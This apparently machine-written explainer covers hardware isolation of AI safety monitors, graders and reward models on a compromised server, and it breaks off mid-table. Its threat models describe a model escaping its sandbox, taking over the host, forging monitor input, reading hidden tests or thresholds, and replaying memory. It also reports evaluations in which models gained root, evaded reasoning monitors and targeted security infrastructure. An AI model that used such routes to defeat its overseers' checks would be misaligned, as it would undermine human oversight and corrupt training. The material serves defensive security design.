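# Hardware isolation of AI safety monitors and reward models on a compromised machine

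## Monitors, reward models and the machine they share

Hardware isolation of an AI safety component means using special processor features to protect the component, a program that judges an AI model, from the rest of the computer it runs on. The component and the model often share a server. An intruder, a dishonest administrator or the model itself can normally read, change or switch off the component after taking control of that server. Some processors, sold mainly to cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud provider, can prevent part of this. How well they protect the component depends on the chip's firmware, on who has physical access to the hardware, and on how the component connects to the model.

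### What the components do

A monitor is a program or model that inspects the actions of another AI model, the watched model, and can flag or block them. Monitors matter most for agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and open network connections on someone's behalf. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes how OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for such agents, monitors network calls. A small process traps every network call the agent makes and forwards it to a supervisor. The supervisor compares the call with a policy, adds any password or key the call needs, and opens the real connection itself. Other monitors are language models that read the agent's actions and judge whether they fit the task. Developers can run monitors in deployment, in tests before release and during training.

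In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's outputs, and the training software adjusts the model towards outputs that score highly. The function can be a simple rule, such as giving one point for a program that runs without error. A reward model is a reward function that developers train, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to score qualities that no simple rule captures, such as helpfulness. An attacker who alters the scores changes what the model learns, and the damage stays in the model even after someone cleans the machine.

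A grader is the code that determines whether an answer passes a test. For a programming task, it typically runs the submitted program against hidden tests and compares the results with an answer key. A pass can count as reward in training or as a point in an evaluation. A model that reads the hidden tests can write a program that passes them and does nothing else, without tampering with anything on the machine.

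There are practical reasons to run these components next to the watched model. A monitor that must approve each action adds less delay when it runs nearby, and a grader has to execute the program that the model wrote.

### Why control of a lower layer is control of the layers above

A server's software comes in layers, and each layer depends on the ones beneath it. Lower layers are closer to the hardware and more powerful.

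| Layer | Its ordinary work | What its controller can do to a monitor higher up |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, with its built-in code | Executes every instruction | Anything; no software can check it |
| Platform firmware (UEFI) | Configures memory and devices before the operating system starts | Start an altered hypervisor or operating system |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Create virtual machines, hand out memory and processor time | Read, rewrite or stop any virtual machine |
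| Guest operating system | Runs the programs inside one virtual machine | Read, rewrite or stop any of those programs |
| Application | Does the user's work; an ordinary monitor lives here | Only what the operating system permits |

The hypervisor is the software that creates and schedules virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The host consists of the physical machine's operating system, hypervisor and management software.

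This order of power comes from how programs reach memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into real ones by looking them up in a page table. The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes these tables and keeps programs from reading each other's data by pointing their tables at different places. The kernel can still read any program's data, because it can point an entry of its own at any page. Virtual machines add a second set of tables, which translate what the guest operating system treats as real addresses into the actual ones. The hypervisor writes this second set, so it has the same power over the guest as the guest's kernel has over a program. In a standard setup the hypervisor manages the guest's memory and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

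An attacker who controls the host can defeat a monitor that runs as an ordinary program. The attacker can copy the monitor's instructions and thresholds out of memory, overwrite its verdict, give it a false account of what the watched model did, or deny it processor time. Ordinary encryption does not prevent this, because it protects data on disk and data crossing a network, but the monitor must hold its data and keys in readable form while it works. Signing the monitor's log does not help either, because the signing key sits in the same memory. A second program that checks the monitor adds little protection if it runs on the same host, because the attacker can tamper with it in the same way. The monitor may therefore keep running and reporting no problems after the attacker has taken control of its reports.

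That attacker may be the watched model itself. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape containers and virtual machines, and they report that later audits found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. Their paper only summarizes these incidents to motivate its own design, but they involve the failure one would expect from the layers. If the monitor runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, the agent does not need to reach the host, because control of the guest operating system is enough.

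One response is to move the monitor down a layer. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum explained that an intrusion detector on the machine it watches has an excellent view but is easy to attack, while one on the network is harder to attack but has little view of what happens inside the machine. They moved the detector outside the watched system and used the hypervisor to keep its view. Some monitors for AI agents now use the same approach. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run the agent in a small virtual machine and place the monitor outside it, on the host, where every file and network operation must pass. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent, their monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. But they assume the host is trustworthy and don't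 consider escape from the virtual machine. Moving a monitor down a layer protects it when the layer above is compromised, but only while its own layer remains secure.

### Trusted execution environments

Some processors make an exception to the order of layers by providing a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the host should be unable to read or change. The host still starts the TEE and gives it processor time. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry's standard definition, which requires "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data or alter the running code. Outsiders include the hypervisor, the system administrators and the owner of the machine. Current server chips provide this protection largely by encrypting memory with keys that no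 software can read.

A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. The protected area contains both the operating system and the programs, so existing software can run there without changes.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on them, whether or not they are reliable, and a fault in any of them can break it. For an ordinary monitor, the TCB is everything listed in the table. For a monitor in a TEE, it shrinks to the processor, the firmware that enforces the isolation, and whatever software runs inside the TEE. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that cloud providers often put their own firmware into the customer's confidential VM, which in some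 cases makes the boundary hard or even impossible to enforce.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of what the machine loaded, which the hardware or trusted firmware records. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. On Arm's server design, for instance, the initial measurement of a confidential VM covers its starting state, including the kernel and the options passed to it.

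Attestation is a signed report of such measurements. Each chip has its own signing key, certified by the manufacturer, so someone elsewhere can check what a TEE started with. Attestation does not prove that the measured software remains uncompromised, as Abdollahi and colleagues note. A monitor with a bug can start correctly, pass the check and be compromised by an attacker a minute later. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation less carefully, as proof that a program "is running as expected".

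### From secure coprocessors to confidential VMs

An early way to protect a computation from its host was to run it on a separate computer. In the 1990s IBM sold secure coprocessors, plug-in cards with a processor and memory inside a casing, which erased their secrets when someone tried to open them. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) applied the same idea in a cheap chip. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies in AI, describes the TPM as a dedicated microcontroller with built-in cryptographic keys, on which trusted computing originally relied. A TPM can provide evidence that a machine started in a known state, but the NCSC, Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, notes that this assurance lasts only until unknown software runs. A TPM also cannot execute programs of the user's choice, so it cannot run a monitor.

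Arm's TrustZone moved the protected area into the main processor. It divides memory into two "worlds" and keeps the ordinary operating system out of the secure one. An industry standard for mobile phones first formally described a TEE in 2006, and most phones today contain one in some form, for example to guard the face template that unlocks the device, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its account of confidential computing because it lacks remote attestation, which would let someone at a distance check what code is running.

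Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, combined isolation with remote attestation. SGX protects part of a single program, called an enclave. Developers had to split their software into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part that dealt with the operating system. This split kept the trusted computing base (TCB) small but made development difficult. *EnclaveX* (2026) cites complex development, limited compatibility and slow performance as obstacles for SGX. Later frameworks put entire applications into enclaves. This removed most of the development work but, as ANSSI observes, also removed the benefit of a small TCB.

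Confidential VMs were designed with the larger TCB from the start. AMD introduced the approach with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), whose current form is SEV-SNP. Intel now offers Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm offers the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Each virtual machine gets its own encryption key, which separates it from the other virtual machines and from the host. Nvidia has since added a comparable mode to its H100 graphics processors and their successors. ANSSI reported that enclaves were still more common in commercial use in late 2025 because they had been available for a decade, but it expected most future development to go into confidential VMs.

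None of these products protects against every attacker. ANSSI considers confidential computing a real improvement to defence in depth, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Sources also disagree about which attacks a TEE should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers simple physical attacks, such as plugging a malicious device into a port, to be in scope, but ANSSI points out that chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The chip makers' position matters most to a buyer because they decide which flaws to repair.

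### Three demands on a reference monitor

A monitor needs more than protection from the host. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic statement of everything it needs. The report was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that some users would be malicious and would write any program they liked. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The panel set three requirements for this mechanism.

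1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same demands.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two demands hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself also fell short as a monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely and testers had already broken into it several times.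 Anderson thought that even if the break-ins had failed, they would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

A TEE mainly helps meet the first requirement, that the monitor be tamper-proof. It keeps the host from altering the monitor's code and data, which is a large part of that requirement, but an attacker can still exploit a bug in the monitor through the inputs it accepts.

A TEE does little to meet the second demand. It protects what happens inside its boundary but cannot control actions that never cross it. If the monitored model has another route to the network, it can bypass even a perfectly protected monitor. The host also still controls processor time, and the Consortium says current TEEs do not address attacks on availability. A host that stops the monitor removes the check, unless the rest of the system blocks every action that lacks an approval.

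Hardware isolation gives some indirect help with the third demand. A TEE takes the host's operating system and hypervisor out of the TCB, but a confidential VM adds a complete guest operating system, far larger than the one Anderson found too big. A language model used as a monitor makes the demand even harder to meet, because no one knows how to analyse its behaviour completely. Hempel and colleagues therefore divide the work. A comparatively simple mechanism holds the agent's actions and applies written rules, and a language model decides only the cases that the rules leave open. They do not rely on the language model being correct, but they still need it, because a version that refused every open case completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks. The language model reads text that an attacker may have written, and this text can cause it to approve an action wrongly. Hardware isolation does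 not prevent this, because the attack arrives through the monitor's normal input and does not alter its protected memory.

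## Deciding what to protect and from which attacker

Whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) is worth using depends on what an attacker could gain by tampering and how much of the machine they can control. Security engineers record both in a threat model, which lists what the design protects, which attackers it protects against, and which parts the engineers assume are secure.

Suppose a company uses a single server to train a model to write software. The model receives a programming task, such as sorting a list of invoices by date, and works on it in a sandbox. The sandbox is a virtual machine with its own kernel, where the model can run commands, read the errors and try again. Before each command runs, a monitor reads it along with the sandbox kernel's log of the files and connections that earlier commands opened. The monitor can block commands unrelated to the task. When the model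 submits its program, a grader runs it in the sandbox on hidden tests and compares the output with an answer key kept outside the sandbox. A reward model then reads the program and scores how clear it is. The training software combines the two results into one reward and uses it to adjust the model. The monitor, the grader, the reward model and the training software all start out as ordinary programs on the host.

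### What each component needs

All three components need verdict integrity, meaning the training software receives the score or decision that the intended code computed. If the model finds a way to turn a fail into a pass, training rewards the trick and makes the model more likely to use it again.

The grader depends most on the secrecy of its tests and answer key. The company can detect an altered verdict by running the saved program again on a clean machine, but this check does not reveal a leak, because a program with the right answers copied into it passes there too. After a leak, the company has to write new tests, because cleaning the server does not make the old ones secret again. No hardware can hide the test inputs from the submitted program, which needs them to run, so the grader can withhold only the expected outputs.

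For the reward model, integrity matters most. Clarity scores can't be checked against an answer key, so nobody would notice if an attacker slightly raised a certain kind of score across thousands of programs. Integrity here includes freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory or storage is the latest version. Suppose the company finds that the reward model overrates long comments and retrains it. An attacker could restore the flaw by putting the old file back, and a signature check alone would accept that file because the company signed it.

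Above all, the monitor needs to receive every command, because it can't check the ones it doesn't receive. Keeping its suspicion thresholds secret also helps, because a model could use them to keep its commands just below the limit.

If the grader or the reward model stops, training stops, which costs money but is easy to notice. A stopped monitor is more dangerous, so the system around it should fail closed, meaning it blocks any action without a valid approval. An attacker can still halt the work but cannot use the outage to avoid the check.

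### Attackers in order of reach

Six attackers could threaten this server. The list runs from the one who controls least to the one who controls most.

1. Code in the sandbox is a program that the model wrote, running with an ordinary user's rights. It can read what the grader places in the sandbox and send input to the components outside.
2. An attacker who controls the sandbox's kernel can falsify the log, hide files and run a different program from the one the model submitted.
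3. A host administrator controls the server's main operating system and hypervisor. This may be an employee, an intruder with a stolen password, or a model that has broken out of its sandbox.
4. An attacker in the platform firmware acts before the operating system starts and can alter whatever loads afterwards.
5. Someone with physical access can attach equipment to the memory or swap parts.
6. The chip vendor designs the processor and certifies the keys that sign attestations.

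The order describes what each attacker controls after succeeding. An attacker does not have to take the steps in turn. For example, a technician with a key to the server room does not need a password.

If the components run as ordinary programs, any attacker with at least a host administrator's access can violate all five properties. The next table assumes the company has moved the monitor, the grader and the reward model into TEEs and changed nothing else.

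| Attacker | Integrity of the verdict | Secrecy of tests and thresholds | Completeness of input | Freshness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox | Holds unless a component has a bug | Fails for anything copied into the sandbox | Holds | Holds | An endless program can stall the grader |
| Sandbox's kernel | Holds unless a component has a bug | Fails for anything copied into the sandbox | Fails, because the kernel writes the log | Fails for the log | Test runs can stop |
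| Host administrator | Holds until the verdict leaves the TEE | Holds, apart from side channels | Fails, because the host delivers the input | Holds in memory, fails on disk | Fails |
| Platform firmware | As above, if the TCB excludes this firmware | As above, if the TCB excludes this firmware | Fails | As above, if the TCB excludes this firmware | Fails |
| Physical access | Chip makers promise nothing | Chip makers promise nothing | Fails | Chip makers promise nothing | Fails |
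| Chip vendor | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The TEE helps most against the host administrator, but even there it leaves gaps. The training software still runs on the host, so an administrator who cannot tamper with the reward model can still change its score when the training software receives it. Side channels, which leak information through timing or patterns of memory access, may reveal part of a secret without breaking the isolation. Stored files also need separate protection. Abdollahi and colleagues state that Arm's confidential VMs do not by themselves protect against someone replacing data on disk with an older version.

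The TEE adds no protection against the sandbox's kernel, because the false information comes from inside the sandbox and the components accept it as normal input. It also fails against the chip vendor because, as Gloria Z explains, whoever can certify the hardware's keys can produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. The company could then send its hidden tests to a fake grader that had passed every check.

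No design covers the whole table, so a useful threat model also lists the attackers it leaves out. Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent in one confidential VM and its supervisor in another. They assume the adversary may control the agent from the start and can later take over the kernel of the agent's VM. They also assume the host may be malicious and may collude with the agent. They trust the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's VM, and they exclude physical attacks and denial of service. They also say what should stay protected if an assumption fails. If an attacker takes over the supervisor, the log entries it has already sent to an outside ledger stay intact. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it still has none of the user's passwords, because the supervisor never gave it the real ones.

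### A hostile operator and a hostile model

Gloria Z describes the usual adversary in confidential computing as a dishonest service provider who wants to cut corners for commercial reasons. Suppose the company has promised a regulator that it monitors all its training, and the regulator does not believe it. The company is already host administrator and owns the server room. It can also cheat without attacking the TEE, by starting a second confidential VM with no monitor in it. Because the two VMs cannot see each other, the first VM's attestation provides no evidence about the second. If the adversary is a state that is secretly breaking a treaty, the regulator also has to consider prepared hardware and pressure on the chip vendor.

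A hostile model on a well-meaning company's server is in a weaker position. It starts as code in the sandbox and has to find a flaw, a careless setting or a stolen password to gain each further level of access. The company wants the monitor to work and can install patches, lock the room, keep administrators' passwords off the machine and unplug the server if something looks wrong. The last two attackers on the list are largely ruled out, unless the model persuades or pays a person to help. Attestation is still useful, but now to the company's other machines, which can use it to check that nobody has altered the components without the company's knowledge.

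In one respect the model is more dangerous than a dishonest administrator, because it writes most of what the components read. It can submit thousands of programs to the grader and the reward model, and training reinforces whatever raised the score, while the administrator has to get past memory encryption. Input-handling bugs in the components therefore deserve more of the company's attention than memory encryption does, at least until the model gains access to the host.

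Once a model has taken over the host, the two cases largely merge. The model has an administrator's powers whatever the real administrator intends, and the sandbox and the host act as a single attacker. A design that assumes the agent and host collude covers this situation, although vendors designed most confidential computing products with a human operator in mind. The model would still lack physical access and the vendor's keys.

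### How far current models can get

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

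In August 2026, OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, which is below Critical. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first Critical model. OpenAI's November assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also rated both GPT-6.2 models as Critical.

Part of the evidence for the September rating closely matches the first steps on the training server. In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to root, the account with full administrative powers. Gaining root on the training server would give the model control of the sandbox's kernel. The next step would be to escape from a virtual machine, which OpenAI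 does not report.

The model could also skip that step by logging in as the host's administrator. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggest that this is realistic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. The models started without a login and had to recover the password hash of an administrator's account, which would give them control of the research department's Windows machines. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

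Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats from AISI. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, and the network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had planned. That flaw weakens the result for a company worried about outsiders, but it matters less for a model in training, which already sits on its developer's machines. More importantly for hardware isolation, AISI had switched off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that uses the hypervisor to keep secrets out of reach of the Windows kernel. This was the defence most similar to a TEE, so the test does not show whether the models could have defeated it.

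AI models still fail to break some targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

A model that is able to attack its own monitor would not necessarily do so. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI also found, as quoted by thezvi, that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests,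 was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A TEE does not prevent that kind of evasion. Incidents have also occurred outside such planned tests. AISI wrote in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that its own incident was one of several across the sector in which agents acted during evaluations in ways their operators had not intended.

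There is little evidence on whether models can compromise firmware. OpenAI mentions no firmware attack in its case for the Critical rating, and the goal in Zero Energy was a password hash, which an attacker can obtain from the operating system. But a model that can find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system may also find them in firmware. A cautious company would assume that the model can become host administrator on the training server, and would treat the server's firmware as an unresolved risk.

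Attackers other than the watched model might also target the server. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. An outside intruder could then use one to take over the host, even if the model in training never tries to leave its sandbox.

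## What the hardware guarantees for code in an isolated environment

Suppose the model in training has taken control of the host, and the company runs the monitor in a confidential VM on the same server. The monitor keeps its suspicion threshold in memory. If the monitor ran in an ordinary VM, the model could use the hypervisor to map the page that holds the threshold and read it.

In a confidential VM, the hypervisor must not be able to read the VM's memory, even though it still allocates the server's memory and processor time. Arm calls its confidential VMs Realms, and its specification describes the change as separating the right to manage a resource from the right to access it. On earlier Arm processors, software that managed a resource could always access it too.

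### How a chip separates management from access

AMD, Intel and Arm all combine ownership checks, memory encryption, protected processor state, and controlled entry and exit, but differ in how much they rely on each.

The chip records who owns each piece of memory, usually in 4-kilobyte pages, and checks that record when software or a device tries to use the memory. The hypervisor can request changes to the record, but it cannot secretly make itself the owner of a page that a confidential VM is using.

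Memory encryption protects data outside the chip. The memory controller encrypts data when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. Intel (2026) warns that encryption alone is not enough for confidential computing. Data sits unencrypted in the chip's caches, and the hypervisor runs on the same chip. Intel's simplest mode also uses one key for the whole machine, so a hypervisor that read the threshold would receive it decrypted. That mode only helps against someone who steals a memory module. A confidential VM therefore has its own key. Software cannot read this key and instead uses a number that identifies it to the memory controller, so the chip has to control which software may use which number.

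The chip must also protect the processor's state. When the monitor compares a command's score with the threshold, both numbers are briefly in registers, the processor's small storage slots. If an interrupt then gives control to the hypervisor, the hypervisor of an ordinary virtual machine could read the registers or change the result of the comparison. On Intel's TDX, a trusted program called the TDX module saves the registers in protected memory and fills them with artificial values before the hypervisor resumes, as Intel (2025) specifies. It restores the real values when the virtual machine continues. AMD's processors have encrypted the registers each time control passes to the hypervisor since 2017.

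The chip gives the monitor controlled ways to communicate with the host. When the monitor requests a service, it controls which registers to expose. Larger items, such as the next command to check, pass through shared pages that the host can read and change at any time. The monitor should copy a command into private memory before checking it, because the host could otherwise supply a harmless command for the check and substitute another before the monitor signs its approval.

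### AMD SEV-SNP

On an AMD server, the hypervisor can read the page that holds the threshold, but it sees only encrypted bytes because the processor fetches the page without the guest's key, as AMD explains in its paper on SEV-SNP. Newer AMD processors have a setting that returns a constant value instead, because changes in the encrypted bytes can still leak information.

Encryption does not stop the hypervisor from writing to the monitor's page. The hypervisor could save an encrypted copy of the page today and put it back tomorrow, after the company has lowered the threshold, and the old copy would decrypt correctly. The two earlier versions of SEV allowed this. SEV-SNP prevents it with the reverse map table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page that the machine can assign and records the page's owner there. Singh explains in *SEV-SNP Overview* that the processor finds the entry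 from the page's physical address and that only special instructions can change it. When the hypervisor tries to write to the monitor's page, the processor looks up the entry, finds that a guest owns the page and raises a fault.

The hypervisor still writes the second set of page tables, which map the guest's addresses to physical memory. It could therefore map the monitor's address for the threshold to a different page without changing the threshold itself. To prevent this, each entry also records the guest address at which its page belongs, and a mismatch causes a fault.

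Because the hypervisor is allowed to give a guest new memory, it could also assign a second page to the address that already holds the threshold. According to enclaive's *Page Validation*, a vendor's guide to SEV-SNP, the processor marks every newly assigned page as not yet validated, and the guest's kernel must run an instruction to accept the page before using it. The kernel can block the substitution by accepting each address only once and treating a second request as an attack. A kernel without this check would accept the substitute page, which is why Singh says that hardware and guest software enforce SEV-SNP's security together.

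The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the processor, AMD's security processor with its firmware, and everything inside the confidential VM. The security processor is included partly because it fills in the reverse map table at startup. *RMPocalypse* (Schlueter and Shinde, 2025) points out that the table's entries protect the table itself, so this protection cannot work until they have been filled in. The paper also presents an attack on that step.

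### Intel TDX

The TDX module, which Intel signs, sits between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. It runs in its own processor mode and in a range of memory that no other software or device can access. The hypervisor calls the module to create a confidential VM, give it memory or run it, and the module checks each request.

The module also keeps the page tables for the guest's private memory. The hypervisor supplies the pages that hold these tables but cannot read or edit them, and they are encrypted with the guest's key. One bit in each guest address determines whether the processor uses these tables or a second set, which the hypervisor manages and which maps shared memory. The hypervisor therefore cannot redirect the monitor's private addresses, as it could in an ordinary virtual machine.

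Two checks then block the forbidden read. The top bits of the physical address hold the key's number, and the processor rejects addresses with a TDX guest's key number unless it is running in the module's mode. The hypervisor therefore has to use an ordinary key number. When it does, the memory controller checks an ownership bit, which shows that the data belongs to a TDX guest, and returns a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted bytes.

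The effect of a forbidden write depends on the server. Some Intel platforms keep the ownership bits in a separate table and silently drop the write. On others, the write corrupts the data but also clears the ownership bit. The monitor's next read of that address triggers a hardware error, and the TDX module marks the VM as dead and never runs it again. On those platforms, a hostile hypervisor can permanently stop the monitor with a single write, but it cannot make the monitor use a false threshold.

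The trusted computing base (TCB) contains the processor, the TDX module, the Intel code that loads it, and the guest's own software. The motherboard's firmware supplies a proposed memory layout, which an Intel routine called MCHECK verifies before TDX can use it.

### Arm CCA

Arm's design stops the read earlier. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes how the Confidential Compute Architecture divides the processor into four worlds: normal, secure, Realm and root. Every page of physical memory, which Arm calls a granule, belongs to one world at a time, and a granule protection table records which. The hypervisor runs in the normal world and can map the threshold's page into its own tables. When it tries to read the page, the hardware raises a fault before any data leaves the memory system, because programs in the normal world may not access Realm granules. The same table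 governs devices, so the hypervisor can't use a network card to fetch the page either.

Only a small piece of firmware in the root world can change the table. Arm calls this firmware the Monitor, but it is unrelated to AI safety monitors, so "root firmware" is the clearer name.

The granule check separates worlds but does not separate one Realm from another. If the company puts its monitor and its grader into two Realms, both belong to the Realm world, so both would pass the check. Another piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), keeps them apart by managing every Realm's page tables. The host creates and runs Realms by sending requests to the RMM. The host can also take memory back from a Realm, but the specification requires that the contents be wiped first, so the threshold does not remain in the page.

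Encryption has a smaller role on Arm's chips than on AMD's. Arm (2022) describes it as a defence mainly against attackers who reboot the machine and read what is left in memory. Arm's security model also requires the root firmware's code to run entirely from memory on the chip, according to Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support*. Equipment attached to the memory modules cannot reach the code there.

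The trusted computing base consists of the processor, the root firmware, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) and the software inside the Realm. Outsiders can inspect open-source versions of the root firmware and the RMM, but the RMM's interface is still changing. Mathew (February 2026) announced a beta of version 2.0 of the RMM specification in *RMMv2.0 implementation plan for TF-RMM*. Version 2.0 is not compatible with version 1.0.

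### Process enclaves, TrustZone and Nitro

SGX applies an ownership check to part of one program, called the enclave. If software outside the enclave tries to read its memory, the processor returns a meaningless constant. SGX has the smallest TCB of these designs because the TCB contains the processor and the enclave's code but no operating system. The enclave therefore depends on the host's operating system for every file and network packet, and its programmers have to treat each reply as a possible attack. That is manageable for a monitor that compares commands with a short list of rules, but much harder for a language model and the large software libraries that run it.

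Mordaunt explains that TrustZone has a single secure world, which typically belongs to the platform's vendor and has a fixed share of the machine. The trusted computing base (TCB) includes the processor and the secure world's firmware and trusted operating system. A monitor there would share the secure world with whatever else the vendor had installed, and a company that rents a server usually cannot install anything there.

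Amazon's Nitro Enclaves protect against a different attacker, one who controls the customer's virtual machine but not the hypervisor. A customer sets aside some of the processors and memory of its rented virtual machine, and Amazon's hypervisor turns them into a second virtual machine, the enclave. The enclave has no disk or network connection, only a local channel to the original machine. Neither an administrator of the original machine nor a model that has taken it over can read the enclave's memory. Because Amazon's hypervisor enforces this separation, the TCB includes that hypervisor and the Nitro cards that manage the server. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists Nitro Enclaves beside SEV, TDX, SGX and CCA, but for a company that worries about a model escaping through the hypervisor, an enclave is closer to an ordinary virtual machine with very few connections.

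### Intel's two integrity modes

An attacker who cannot read the threshold might still try to change it. Intel offers two modes for detecting this in TDX and in current versions of SGX.

In logical integrity mode, the chip relies on the ownership bit alone. This is enough against a hypervisor, because the memory controller either drops the hypervisor's write or records that it did not come from the guest. The chip does not detect the change if a person alters data on its way to the memory module and leaves the bit unchanged.

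Cryptographic integrity mode adds a tag to each 64-byte block of memory. The chip computes the tag from the encrypted data, its address, the ownership bit and a secret key, and checks it at every read. Intel's paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. With 28 bits, a random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts. A failed attempt normally kills the VM, so an attacker is unlikely to get many. The chip stores the tags in space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so the server can repair fewer ordinary memory faults.

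The cryptographic integrity mode is useful even if no attacker can enter the server room. Software that accesses a row of memory cells very rapidly can sometimes flip bits in neighbouring rows, even ones it has no permission to write. This attack is called Rowhammer, and a model that controls the host could try it on the monitor's memory. Intel lists better protection against such attacks as an advantage of this mode.

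### Why large-memory designs gave up freshness

A tag proves that the right key produced the data for this address, but not that the data is the latest version. Suppose the monitor approves a harmless command and stores the verdict "allow", then writes "block" in the same place for the next command. If someone with equipment on the memory bus stops the second write from reaching memory, the monitor may later read back the old "allow", which is correctly encrypted and has a valid tag.

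The first SGX processors could detect when an attacker replaced a block of memory with an older copy. They kept a counter for each 64-byte block, increased it at every write and included it in the block's tag, so an old block no longer matched. There were too many counters to store on the chip, so most were kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could roll them back along with the data. SGX therefore protected them with an integrity tree, in which each level of counters is protected by a smaller level above it, until the last level is small enough to keep on the chip.

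The tree takes up more space and takes longer to check as the memory it covers grows. Suppose each block of counters holds eight counters. The first SGX processors reserved 128 megabytes of protected memory, or about two million blocks, and seven levels of counters reduce that to a single block (8⁷ = 2,097,152). One terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks and needs twelve levels. The counters would take up another 146 gigabytes, and in the worst case the chip would have to fetch twelve more blocks to check one. Caching recently used counters avoids many of these fetches, but a program that jumps around in a large memory would still run slowly.

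A rule-based monitor fits easily into 128 megabytes. A language model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes, more than a hundred times as much. Cloud customers' databases were also too large. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain that TDX, SEV-SNP and the newer large-memory version of SGX all omit freshness from their memory encryption so that they can handle large cloud workloads. They also built a device that drops writes to memory on such servers.

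Without this kind of freshness, an attacker with physical access can replay old memory contents to a confidential VM, but the hypervisor alone cannot. To replay an old block, the hypervisor must write it into the guest's memory or redirect the guest to another page, and the ownership checks block both. If the model has taken over the host but has no physical access to the hardware, the monitor can still trust that its memory is current, as long as those checks work.

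### Guarantees by technology

The entries in the table hold if the TCB works as specified, and they don't cover side channels. The first word in each cell covers attacks by hostile host software, and the second covers attacks by someone with equipment attached to the memory. The entries for TDX and current SGX follow Intel's April 2026 list.

| Technology | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness in memory | Availability |
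|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | No / No | No / No | No / No | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes / Partial | Yes / No | Yes / No | No |
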